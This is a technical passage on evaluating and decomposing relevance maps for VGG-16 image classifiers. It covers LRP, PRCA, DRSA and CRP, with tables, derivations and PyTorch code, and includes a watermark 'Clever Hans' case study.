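On VGG-16, LRP here means the composite described earlier, which should match Gradient × Input at Conv4_3. If it does, the whole improvement of about 1.3 on each VGG-16 comes from the rules below that layer. This supports using gamma between that layer and the pixels, but is not evidence for changing the rules above Conv4_3.

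Chormai and colleagues did not always choose the setting with the best patch-flipping score. Of the five values of gamma they tried for NFNet-F0, 0.01 gave an AUPC of 3.54 and 0.1 gave a worse 3.64. They used 0.1 because its maps were less noisy and easier to interpret. That is sensible for maps that people will look at, and it shows that patch flipping doesn't necessarily penalise noise that a reader would find distracting.

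Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured localisation on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a Keras VGG-16 and the correct class. In the table, "small objects" have a bounding box that covers at most a quarter of the image. Higher scores are better.

| Backend | Weighted score | Share of red, small objects | Share of red, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, flat rule at the pixels | 1.902 | 0.397 | 0.714 |
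| Composite, alpha 2 | 1.797 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Composite, alpha 1 | 1.704 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 in every layer | 1.702 | 0.332 | 0.706 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.640 | 0.312 | 0.710 |
| z-plus in every layer | 1.609 | 0.306 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 1.347 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 0.128 | 0.547 |

Two rows of the original table have the same label, "alpha 2 in every layer". The row with 1.797 is presumably the composite, which would otherwise be missing from the table.

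The authors conclude that composites clearly outperform the other methods, and this holds for the weighted score and for small objects. Without weighting, however, the composite with alpha 1 scores 0.690 over all images, below z-plus at 0.699 and Guided Backpropagation at 0.710. Many ImageNet objects fill most of the picture, and almost any map scores well on those.

The choice of photographs can affect which method scores higher. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the older CaffeNet on Pascal VOC, whose pictures often contain several classes of object. LRP-0 had a weighted score of 2.13 there and z-plus had 1.49, the reverse of their order on ImageNet. The best composite scored 2.72.

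Besides the effect of depth on LRP-0, the paper points out that LRP-alpha-beta tends to mark every object in a picture, which matters little when there is only one object.

### Reasons to distrust a good score

A photograph with patches missing doesn't look like anything in the training data, so part of any fall in the score may be caused by grey squares or blurred edges rather than by lost evidence. The result also depends on how the patches are filled. Blurring a patch of an orange removes the texture of the peel but leaves the colour, so if the network relies on colour, the score may hardly change. If the ranking of two backends reverses when the filling changes, patch flipping hasn't established which is better.

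The test also cannot detect detail smaller than a patch. Two maps with the same total in every 16 by 16 patch get the same score, even if one traces the stripes of a cat and the other is a blur. This favours smooth maps that cover the object, because finer detail does not improve the score and red and blue values that alternate within a patch largely cancel before the patches are ranked.

Vukadin and colleagues repeat an objection by Ju and colleagues, who argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method. If so, a good score means only that a map agrees with that method. In the comparison above, the objection applies especially to Shapley value sampling. That method calculated relevance by removing 16 by 16 patches, and the test then removed patches of the same size. This similarity may partly explain its lead on the torchvision model.

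Patch flipping uses only the order of the patches. Cubing every patch's relevance would leave the AUPC and ABPC unchanged, but it would turn values of 2 and −1 into 8 and −1. The scores therefore can't show whether a map has the right amount of blue, and the LRP rules differ largely in how much blue they produce.

Localisation scoring assumes that the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object's bounding box or everything outside it with average colours. The logit fell more sharply when they covered the object, especially if it was small. That supports the assumption on average, but not for every class. In the "carton" example, a map that correctly marked the watermark could get a lower localisation score for doing so.

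Stability doesn't prove that a map is good either. As Vukadin and colleagues point out, a backend that returned the same map for every photograph would be perfectly stable. The small changes under noise in the z-plus row count in its favor only because the same map also does well at patch flipping.

A backend can also score well while ignoring the class, as we saw with Guided Backpropagation in the previous section. Z-plus has one of the highest ABPCs in Gibaru and Nyiri's table and a class correlation of 1.00. If its map for the runner-up class ranks the pixels the same way, that map could get almost the same ABPC for the right class.

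To test whether a backend's map depends on the class, one can make a map for the runner-up class, use it to choose which patches to remove, and record the logit of the predicted class. A class-dependent backend should score clearly worse with this map than with the predicted class's map, at least when the two classes rely on different regions.

Vukadin and colleagues address the same problem with mosaics of four photographs. They explain the class of one photograph and score maps higher for relevance that falls in its quarter. This is a useful test of class dependence, because a map that doesn't depend on the class will mark objects in all four quarters. They combine it with a removal test that chooses pixels by the absolute value of input times gradient, so part of their score still relies on another attribution method.

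### Scoring a Conv4_3 map

All the patch-flipping and localisation scores above are for maps of the image, not of Conv4_3. Testing the inner layer directly is easy because each 16 by 16 patch lines up with a 2 by 2 block of the 28 by 28 grid. The following code computes the ABPC in logits from the tensor `R` of the earlier example, removing 14 patches at a time:

```python
from torchvision.transforms.functional import gaussian_blur

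patch = F.avg_pool2d(R.sum(1, keepdim=True), 2).flatten()   # 196 values
blur = gaussian_blur(x, 31, 10.0)

@torch.no_grad()
def area(order):
    keep, scores = torch.ones(196), [model(x)[0, t]]
    for chunk in order.split(14):
        keep[chunk] = 0
        m = F.interpolate(keep.view(1, 1, 14, 14), scale_factor=16)
        scores.append(model(m * x + (1 - m) * blur)[0, t])
    return torch.trapezoid(torch.stack(scores), dx=1 / 14)

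order = patch.argsort(descending=True)
abpc = area(order.flip(0)) - area(order)
```

For the swap test, `R` comes from the runner-up class while `t` stays the same. The blur strength is arbitrary, so at least one other filling is worth trying. A single photograph provides little evidence, but with a few hundred, one can subtract one backend's score from the other's on each photograph and check whether the average difference is larger than its uncertainty.

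Running the code on both the Conv4_3 map and the pixel map, with pixel relevance summed over the same 196 patches, shows whether propagating relevance down to the pixels improves the ranking of regions. If it doesn't, the pixel map may still show finer detail, but this test provides no evidence that the detail is correct.

### Matching the backend to the purpose

The table combines these measurements with the class tests from the previous section.

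| Purpose | Backend to try first | Main reason | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue evidence at Conv4_3 | LRP-0 above the layer, which equals Gradient × Input there | Keeps inhibition and depends on the class | Published scores cover only maps of the image |
| Red and blue evidence at the pixels | LRP-0 above Conv4_3, LRP-gamma below | AUPC of 5.78, against 7.08 for Gradient × Input | Gamma weakens some of the blue |
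| Stable map of the main object | z-plus or deep Taylor | ABPC of 0.431 and little change under noise | Almost the same map for other classes |
| Locating a small object | Composite with alpha 2 and the flat rule at the pixels | Best weighted localisation, 1.902 | Assumes that the network relies on the object |
| Estimating the effect of missing regions | Shapley value sampling on patches | Measures removal directly | About 4,900 forward passes per map |
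| Comparison with a chosen reference image | Integrated Gradients | Relevance adds up to the difference between the two logits | Pixels that match the reference get nothing |

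## Splitting the evidence at Conv4_3 into separate components

All the maps measured so far merge every reason for a class score into one picture. In the basketball photograph, the court, the players and the ball are all red, but the map doesn't show whether the network detected them with the same feature or different ones. When two reasons overlap on the same pixels and one raises the logit while the other lowers it, the map shows only the difference.

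Chormai and colleagues separate the reasons by attributing in two steps:

1. Divide the logit among $K$ groups of features at Conv4_3. Group $k$ gets the relevance $R_k$.
2. Divide each $R_k$ among the pixels. This gives $R_{pk}$, the joint contribution of pixel $p$ and group $k$.

With LRP, the second step repeats the backward pass from Conv4_3 to the image once per group, starting each pass with only that group's relevance. Biases aside, the $R_{pk}$ add up to the logit. LRP divides relevance in proportions that depend on the activations and not on the relevance being divided, so the $K$ maps also add up to the ordinary map at every pixel.

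### Relevance along a direction

Chormai and colleagues group directions in the 512-dimensional space of activations rather than individual channels, because a feature such as "jersey" may involve many channels at once. Each direction is a fixed mixture of channels, and a group of directions spans a subspace.

Take one position of the 28 by 28 grid, with its activation vector $a$ and context vector $c$ (relevance divided by activation). Let $U$ be an orthogonal 512 by 512 matrix, which describes a rotation or reflection, and cut its columns into blocks $U_1,\dots,U_K$. The coordinates of $a$ along the directions in block $k$ are $h_k = U_k^\top a$. Because $UU^\top$ is the identity, adding the parts back together restores the activations:

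$$a = \sum_k U_k h_k .$$

Inserting this step and its reversal as a "virtual layer" leaves the network's output unchanged, but it gives LRP a place to stop. Unit $j$ is now a sum of $K$ contributions $(U_k h_k)_j$, so LRP-0 divides its relevance in proportion to them:

$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{(U_k h_k)_j}{a_j}\,R_j = \sum_j (U_k h_k)_j\,c_j = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c).$$

The sums run over active units, and the formula assumes that inactive ones have no relevance. Conservation follows from the same property of $U$:

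$$\sum_k R_k = a^\top \Big(\sum_k U_k U_k^\top\Big) c = a^\top c = \sum_j R_j .$$

The same $U$ applies at every position, and a component's relevance for the whole image is the sum of its relevance over all 784 positions. LRP continues to the pixels from a value for every unit, which for component $k$ and unit $j$ is $a_j\,(U_k U_k^\top c)_j$.

### PRCA: the most relevant directions

Principal relevant component analysis, or PRCA, looks for the $d$ directions that together have the highest average relevance:

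$$\max_U\ \mathbb{E}\big[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad U^\top U = I_d .$$

Here $U$ has only $d$ columns. The objective equals the trace of $U^\top\,\mathbb{E}[ac^\top]\,U$, which doesn't change if one replaces the matrix in the middle by the average of itself and its transpose. For a symmetric matrix, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues maximise this trace. The solution is therefore the top $d$ eigenvectors of

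$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top],$$

and the average relevance along each one is half its eigenvalue. Replacing $c$ with $a$ turns PRCA into ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) without centring, which looks for directions of high activation whether or not the class score depends on them.

A layer with two channels and a single position is enough to show how PRCA works. Let $a = (4, 3)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, so the logit ignores the first channel and the units have relevance $(0, 3)$. Then

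$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4\\ 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 8 and −2.

| Direction | Coordinate of $a$ | Coordinate of $c$ | Relevance | Relevance of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)/\sqrt5$, PRCA | 4.47 | 0.89 | 4 | (1.6, 2.4) |
| $(2, -1)/\sqrt5$, remainder | 2.24 | −0.45 | −1 | (−1.6, 0.6) |
| Both together | – | – | 3 | (0, 3) |

PCA would choose the direction of $a$ itself, $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has a relevance of 3 and leaves nothing over.

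The PRCA direction has more relevance than the whole layer, so the remainder has a relevance of −1. The remainder is negative at any single position where $a$ and $c$ point in different directions, because the relevances of the two components are half of $a^\top c \pm \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert$. The first channel, which has no effect on the logit, is red in one component and equally blue in the other. Blue in a component map can therefore come from the choice of directions, even if no unit at Conv4_3 has negative relevance. For the same reason, taking the eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues is not a reliable way to look for counter-evidence.

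With detached copies of `a` and `g` from the earlier code, collected for many training images of one class, PRCA needs only a few lines:

```python
S = torch.zeros(512, 512)
for a, g in pairs:                       # one image at a time
    A = a[0].flatten(1).T                # 784 x 512 activations
    C = (g * (a > 0))[0].flatten(1).T    # 784 x 512 context vectors
    S += A.T @ C
u = torch.linalg.eigh(S + S.T).eigenvectors[:, -1:]
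part = A * (C @ u @ u.T)                 # 784 x 512
```

`part` is the component's relevance at Conv4_3 for the last image. Summing `part` over channels gives a 28 by 28 map, and starting the lower LRP pass from `part` gives a pixel map. The factor `(a > 0)` sets the context entries of inactive units to zero, as the LRP version requires.

### DRSA: several components at once

PRCA separates one subspace from the rest. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis, or DRSA, divides the whole activation space into $K$ subspaces that should each carry a different part of the evidence. Its objective is

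$$\max_U\ \mathbb{M}^{0.5}_{k}\ \mathbb{M}^{2}_{n}\big[\max(0, R_{k,n})\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad U^\top U = I,$$

where $n$ runs over sampled positions in training images. The operator $\mathbb{M}^p$ is a generalised mean: raise the values to the power $p$, average them, then take the $p$-th root.

The inner mean, with $p = 2$, favours components that are very relevant in a few places over components that are mildly relevant everywhere. Relevances of 10 and 0 give 7.1, while 5 and 5 give 5. The outer mean, with $p = 0.5$, favours an even division among the components. Pooled relevances of 9 and 1 give 4, while 5 and 5 give 5. Without the outer mean's preference for even division, nearly all the evidence could end up in one subspace.

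No formula gives the best $U$, so Chormai and colleagues search for it:

1. Start from a random orthogonal matrix and cut it into $K$ equal blocks.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the objective.
3. Restore orthogonality by replacing $U$ with $U(U^\top U)^{-1/2}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 iterations.

They run the optimization from three starting points and keep the result with the highest objective value. At Conv4_3 this takes about ten minutes on a Quadro RTX 5000 graphics card. They learn the subspaces once per class and then apply them to new images. A person still has to look at the maps and decide what each component represents.

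The DRSA objective counts only positive relevance, so it separates distinct kinds of evidence but does not reward isolating counter-evidence. Counter-evidence, shown in blue, can therefore end up in any subspace. The published examples are also favourable cases, because to illustrate a class, Chormai and colleagues draw 1,000 random sets of images and show the set with the highest DRSA objective.

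### Filtering by channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP; Achtibat et al., 2023) also filters the backward pass, but treats each channel as a concept. In the notation above, $U$ is the identity matrix and every block has one column, so $R_k$ is the channel's ordinary relevance. CRP needs no training and illustrates each channel with the images in which that channel is most relevant.

Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, applied CRP to VGG-16 and had the language model GPT-4o name the channels and write an explanation. For a photograph of a lizard, which the network classified as an American chameleon with 86% confidence, the five most relevant channels were:

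| Name given by the language model | Share |
|---|---|
| Lizards | 40.62% |
| Elongated shapes with distinct edges | 21.35% |
| Elongated green leaves or stems | 21.29% |
| Rough, scaly texture | 8.60% |
| Circular holes or openings | 8.14% |

These shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of the five channels' combined relevance. The lizard channel could account for much less than 41% of the logit.

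Using a language model to name channels can also add explanations that CRP doesn't support. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, one relevant channel responded to the French fries, though its typical images showed wooden sticks lying in parallel. The language model's explanation was that fries often accompany cheeseburgers. This is true, but CRP had shown only that a channel that responds to parallel bars raised the score.

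The lizard example suggests why single channels can be too small a unit. Two of the five channels have names that describe elongated shapes, and a direction that mixes those two might describe the evidence better.

### Where the backend enters

In the first step, the backend determines $c$, and therefore which directions PRCA and DRSA find. In the second step, it determines how each component's relevance spreads over the pixels.

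With the settings of Chormai and colleagues, Gradient × Input and LRP have nearly the same $c$ at Conv4_3, as explained earlier. Most of the difference between their component maps should therefore come from the second step.

Integrated Gradients also fits the formula for $R_k$ exactly if its path starts from a layer of zeros. Its $c$ is the gradient averaged along that path. The difficulty comes in the second step, which follows another path, from a blank image to the photograph. At every point on it the activations are different, so $c$ has to be computed again with its own 100 steps. Chormai and colleagues avoid this nested calculation by freezing $c$ at its value for the photograph and explaining

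$$\widehat R_k(x) = (U_k^\top a(x))^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

instead, in which only the activations vary with the image $x$.

Shapley values also need an approximation in the first step, because adding and removing directions does not give the product form. Chormai and colleagues therefore use the LRP rule to pass the channels' Shapley values on to the directions. They again freeze $c$ in the second step. Otherwise, every partly blanked image would need its own Shapley calculation at Conv4_3, for a total of about 63 million passes through the upper layers per photograph.

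Unlike the component maps from LRP, those from Integrated Gradients or Shapley values with $c$ frozen do not add up to the method's ordinary map at each pixel, so they are not strictly a decomposition of it.

### One direction against the whole layer

Chormai and colleagues tested the components on 50 ImageNet classes, taking every twentieth class in the list. For each class they drew 500 training images and recorded the activation and context vectors at 20 random positions per image, which gave 10,000 pairs. They then measured the area under the patch-flipping curve (AUPC, lower is better) on separate validation images.

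The table gives the results at Conv4_3 of the torchvision VGG-16 when only one direction is kept.

| Relevance kept at Conv4_3 | LRP | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 dimensions | 5.97 | 5.30 |
| One PRCA direction | 5.36 | 5.75 |
| One PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.07 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 7.30 |
| One random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 |

The map from one PRCA direction ranked the patches better than the map from the whole layer under LRP, but worse under Shapley value sampling. PRCA beat the other single directions with both methods, although its lead over PCA fell from 2.56 under LRP to 0.32 under Shapley value sampling. The error bars are at most 0.30.

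The "most relevant channel" row uses CRP's method of selecting channels. CRP users normally look at several channels, so testing only one puts CRP at a disadvantage. Still, the comparison shows that one well-chosen mixture of channels can hold far more of the evidence than any one of them.

Chormai and colleagues suggest that PRCA beats the whole layer because it leaves out inhibitory signals that hide mildly relevant features. Their measurements of total relevance fit this explanation. Under LRP, the pixel relevance averaged 11.47 for the whole layer and 13.63 for the PRCA direction, so the other 511 dimensions contributed about −2.2. Under Shapley value sampling, the averages were 17.22 and 44.69, so the other dimensions contributed about −27.5. As in the two-channel example, part of that negative remainder may simply balance an oversized first component.

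The Shapley figures also show that more relevance doesn't mean a better map. The PRCA direction had 2.6 times the relevance of the whole layer but scored worse.

The advantage over the whole layer may be specific to this model. With LRP on the NetDissect version of VGG-16, one PRCA direction scored 4.91 and the whole layer 4.98, which is well within the error bars. On NFNet-F0, the PRCA direction did slightly worse than the whole layer, at 3.84 against 3.75. A single direction therefore preserves most of what patch flipping can measure, but it does not reliably improve on the full map.

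### Four components, and the effect of removing more patches

To test DRSA, Chormai and colleagues made one map per component and ran patch flipping on all of them in parallel. At each step they removed every patch that any component selected.

| Components at Conv4_3 | LRP | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One map of the whole layer | 5.97 | 5.54 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 |
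| Channels grouped by NetDissect concept | 3.36 | 3.30 |
| Four subspaces from activations alone | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Four DRSA subspaces | 2.81 | 2.52 |

The error bars are at most 0.20 for LRP and 0.25 for Shapley value sampling. The Shapley value for the whole layer is 5.54 here and 5.30 in the previous table because this comparison used only ten validation images per class for Shapley value sampling.

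DRSA had the lowest AUPC with both backends, but random subspaces already produced much of its improvement over the whole layer. They accounted for 1.90 of the 3.16 points (60%) under LRP and 2.58 of the 3.02 points (85%) under Shapley value sampling.

Removing patches for four components at once could produce such a gain without any disentangling. Suppose the maps are useless and the score falls in proportion to the area removed. With one map, the score averages half its starting value over the whole run. With four unrelated maps, only $(1-t)^4$ of the image is left once each has selected a fraction $t$ of the patches, and the score averages a fifth of its starting value.

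This calculation assumes that the horizontal axis shows the patches selected by a single component. If it shows the fraction of the image actually removed, the useless maps average one half in both cases. That fraction is the better choice for repeating the test because it makes results for different numbers of components comparable.

The fairer comparison is between DRSA and the random subspaces, which also remove patches for four maps. DRSA leads them by 1.26 under LRP and 0.44 under Shapley value sampling. Each backend was used both to find the directions and to draw the maps, so the larger lead under LRP could come from either step. Running Shapley value sampling on the directions found with LRP, and LRP on those found with Shapley value sampling, would separate the two effects.

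A stricter control would cut the ordinary map into four regions and remove the most relevant patches from each. If this control scored as well as DRSA, the benefit would come from spreading the removals over the image.

In the "activations alone" row, the activation vector replaces the context vector, so the analysis uses no information about how the class score responds. It does worse than DRSA by only 0.39 and 0.24, and the two tie at 1.96 on NFNet-F0. Much of the structure that DRSA finds is therefore already present in the activations. DRSA also generally did better at Conv3_3 and Conv5_3, and in most cases with two, eight or sixteen components.

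Among the 50 classes, "zebra" gained the most from the split, ahead of "drilling platform" and "steam locomotive". Its four components covered the body, the legs, the upper part of the body, and other features.

Chormai and colleagues also measured how separate the components were without removing any patches. They took the highest relevance any component gave each patch, summed these values, and subtracted the total relevance of the most relevant component. Identical components score zero if their relevance is positive. Under LRP, DRSA scored 7.24, subspaces from activations alone scored 5.03, and random subspaces scored 2.16.

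This measure avoids the problem with multiple removals but can give a high score to components that cancel each other out. If one component gives two patches relevances of 10 and −10, and another gives them −10 and 10, the score is 20, though the ordinary map is blank. A useful check is to compare the components' combined red and blue with those of the ordinary map. If the components have far more of both, the division has created opposing relevance that cancels in the total.

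### The watermark behind "carton"

VGG-16 was already known to rely on Chinese watermarks for the class "carton" when Chormai and colleagues used this as a test. They split the evidence for "carton" into four DRSA components at Conv4_3, with LRP as the backend. In the maps of typical training images, only one of the four components marked the watermark prominently.

Chormai and colleagues then scored 100 other training images, 42 of which had a watermark, by the relevance of that component. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.909, so a random watermarked image scored higher than a random clean one about 91% of the time. SpRAy, an older method that clusters whole relevance maps, reached 0.842 with its best cluster. They expect DRSA's advantage to grow if an artefact moves around the image, because whole maps are then harder to group.

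To reduce the watermark's influence, they subtracted the component's relevance from the "carton" logit. The component also contained evidence unrelated to the watermark, especially negative evidence, so they subtracted only the excess over its average in training images of cartons:

$$f_{\text{refined}}(x) = f(x) - \max\big(0,\ R_k(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_k]\big).$$

Accuracy rose by 3.6 points, to just under 80%, on the test images with pasted watermarks described earlier, and stayed about the same on clean images. Retraining the last layer on images with artificial watermarks raised accuracy more, by 4.8 points, but it required making those images and deciding how many to include. With DRSA, someone only had to recognise the watermark in a map.

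Subtracting $R_k$ from the logit can give a different result from deleting the component at Conv4_3 and rerunning the layers above. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that the two agree if everything above the chosen layer is a linear function plus a constant. In that case, removing a component, inserting it alone and computing Gradient × Input all give it the same contribution. The contributions and a fixed baseline then add up to the output of the model rebuilt from the components.

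For other networks, the discrepancy is bounded by how quickly the gradient can change. Neither result covers the upper part of VGG-16, because its ReLUs make the gradient jump. DRSA's subspaces together reconstruct the activations exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that removing component $k$ lowers the logit by $R_k$.

A test with 42 watermarked images in 100 is also fairly easy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several ways of correcting such flaws when data are scarce and almost every image follows the misleading pattern. In these conditions, SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups of exceptions. The exceptions were also too rare in the validation data to guide the choice of settings.

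The study did not include DRSA, so its advantage over SpRAy remains untested under those conditions. DRSA may face a similar difficulty, because its objective favours large amounts of relevance over rare but informative cases. Methods that use explanations generally did better in the study than those that don't, and the most consistent method adds counterfactual images to the training data.

### Manipulated maps of a Tibetan terrier

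Small changes to an image can alter its relevance map while barely changing the prediction. Chormai and colleagues used an existing attack to do this to 50 validation images of the class "Tibetan terrier". The attack makes invisible changes to the pixels until the LRP map resembles the map of a random image from another class. They then split each manipulated map with PRCA, using directions learned from 500 unaltered training images of terriers.

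The full manipulated map was closer to the attacker's target than to the original map, but the map of the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original. Most of the forgery was in the remainder. Its red areas looked much like the target, and its blue areas resembled parts of the original map with the sign reversed. As more PRCA directions were added, their combined map came to resemble the target.

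The reversed copy is expected, given the two-channel example. Where the first direction has more red than the full map, the remainder must be blue. Reading that blue as evidence against "terrier" would be a mistake.

In this experiment, the attack barely affected one direction for one class. That isn't enough to conclude that PRCA protects a map from forgery, because the attack targeted the full map. Someone who knew about the PRCA check could try to manipulate the first component as well.

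### Later tests of relevant directions and channels

If PRCA finds the directions that matter for a class, those directions should also help in training a smaller network to copy the larger one. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an altered PRCA. It looks for directions that express the margin between the two most probable classes instead of a single logit. To make the result more stable, it also adds two terms to the objective that reward directions in which the activations or the context vectors are large.

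The small network learned to match the large one only within the chosen subspace of each layer. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, for subspaces chosen by PRCA, by PCA or at random.

| Classes to learn | PRCA | PCA | Random | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 0.5 |
| Insects | 85.3 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 0.7 |
| People | 60.9 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 1.9 |
| Wading birds | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 0.5 |
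| Trucks | 89.1 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 1.5 |
| Domestic cats | 73.1 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 1.3 |

PRCA beat PCA on five of the six tasks, but always by less than the largest standard error, and it lost on domestic cats by more than that. For this purpose, information about how the output responds added little to information about which activations are large. PRCA had a much clearer advantage in patch flipping on VGG-16, at least under LRP. The two tests measure different things, since a student network can use directions that contribute little to the teacher's current score.

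A further question is whether a channel that looks relevant in a set of maps is connected to the class at all, or only appears so by chance. With 512 channels at Conv4_3, some will stand out in any small sample. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this, which can use CRP relevance as its input:

1. Sum each channel's relevance over all positions, for every input and class.
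2. Group channels with strongly correlated scores into a tree of nested clusters.
3. Starting with the whole layer, test whether a cluster's scores carry information about the true outcome beyond what the other channels provide.
4. Test the smaller clusters inside it only if the larger one passes.

The threshold is stricter for smaller clusters. With an overall error rate of 5%, a single channel among 512 would need a p-value below about 0.0001. If the individual tests are valid, using a separate sample to build the tree keeps the layer's chance of any false discovery below the chosen error rate.

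The method was first used on a convolutional network that predicts which stretches of DNA are accessible in different types of zebrafish cell. The clusters that passed the test corresponded to known regulatory patterns in DNA. Biologists can check such patterns against a database, but there is no list of the features that VGG-16 should use for "basketball". The procedure requires only a fixed network, a score for each unit and a valid test, so it could also be applied to the channels of Conv4_3.
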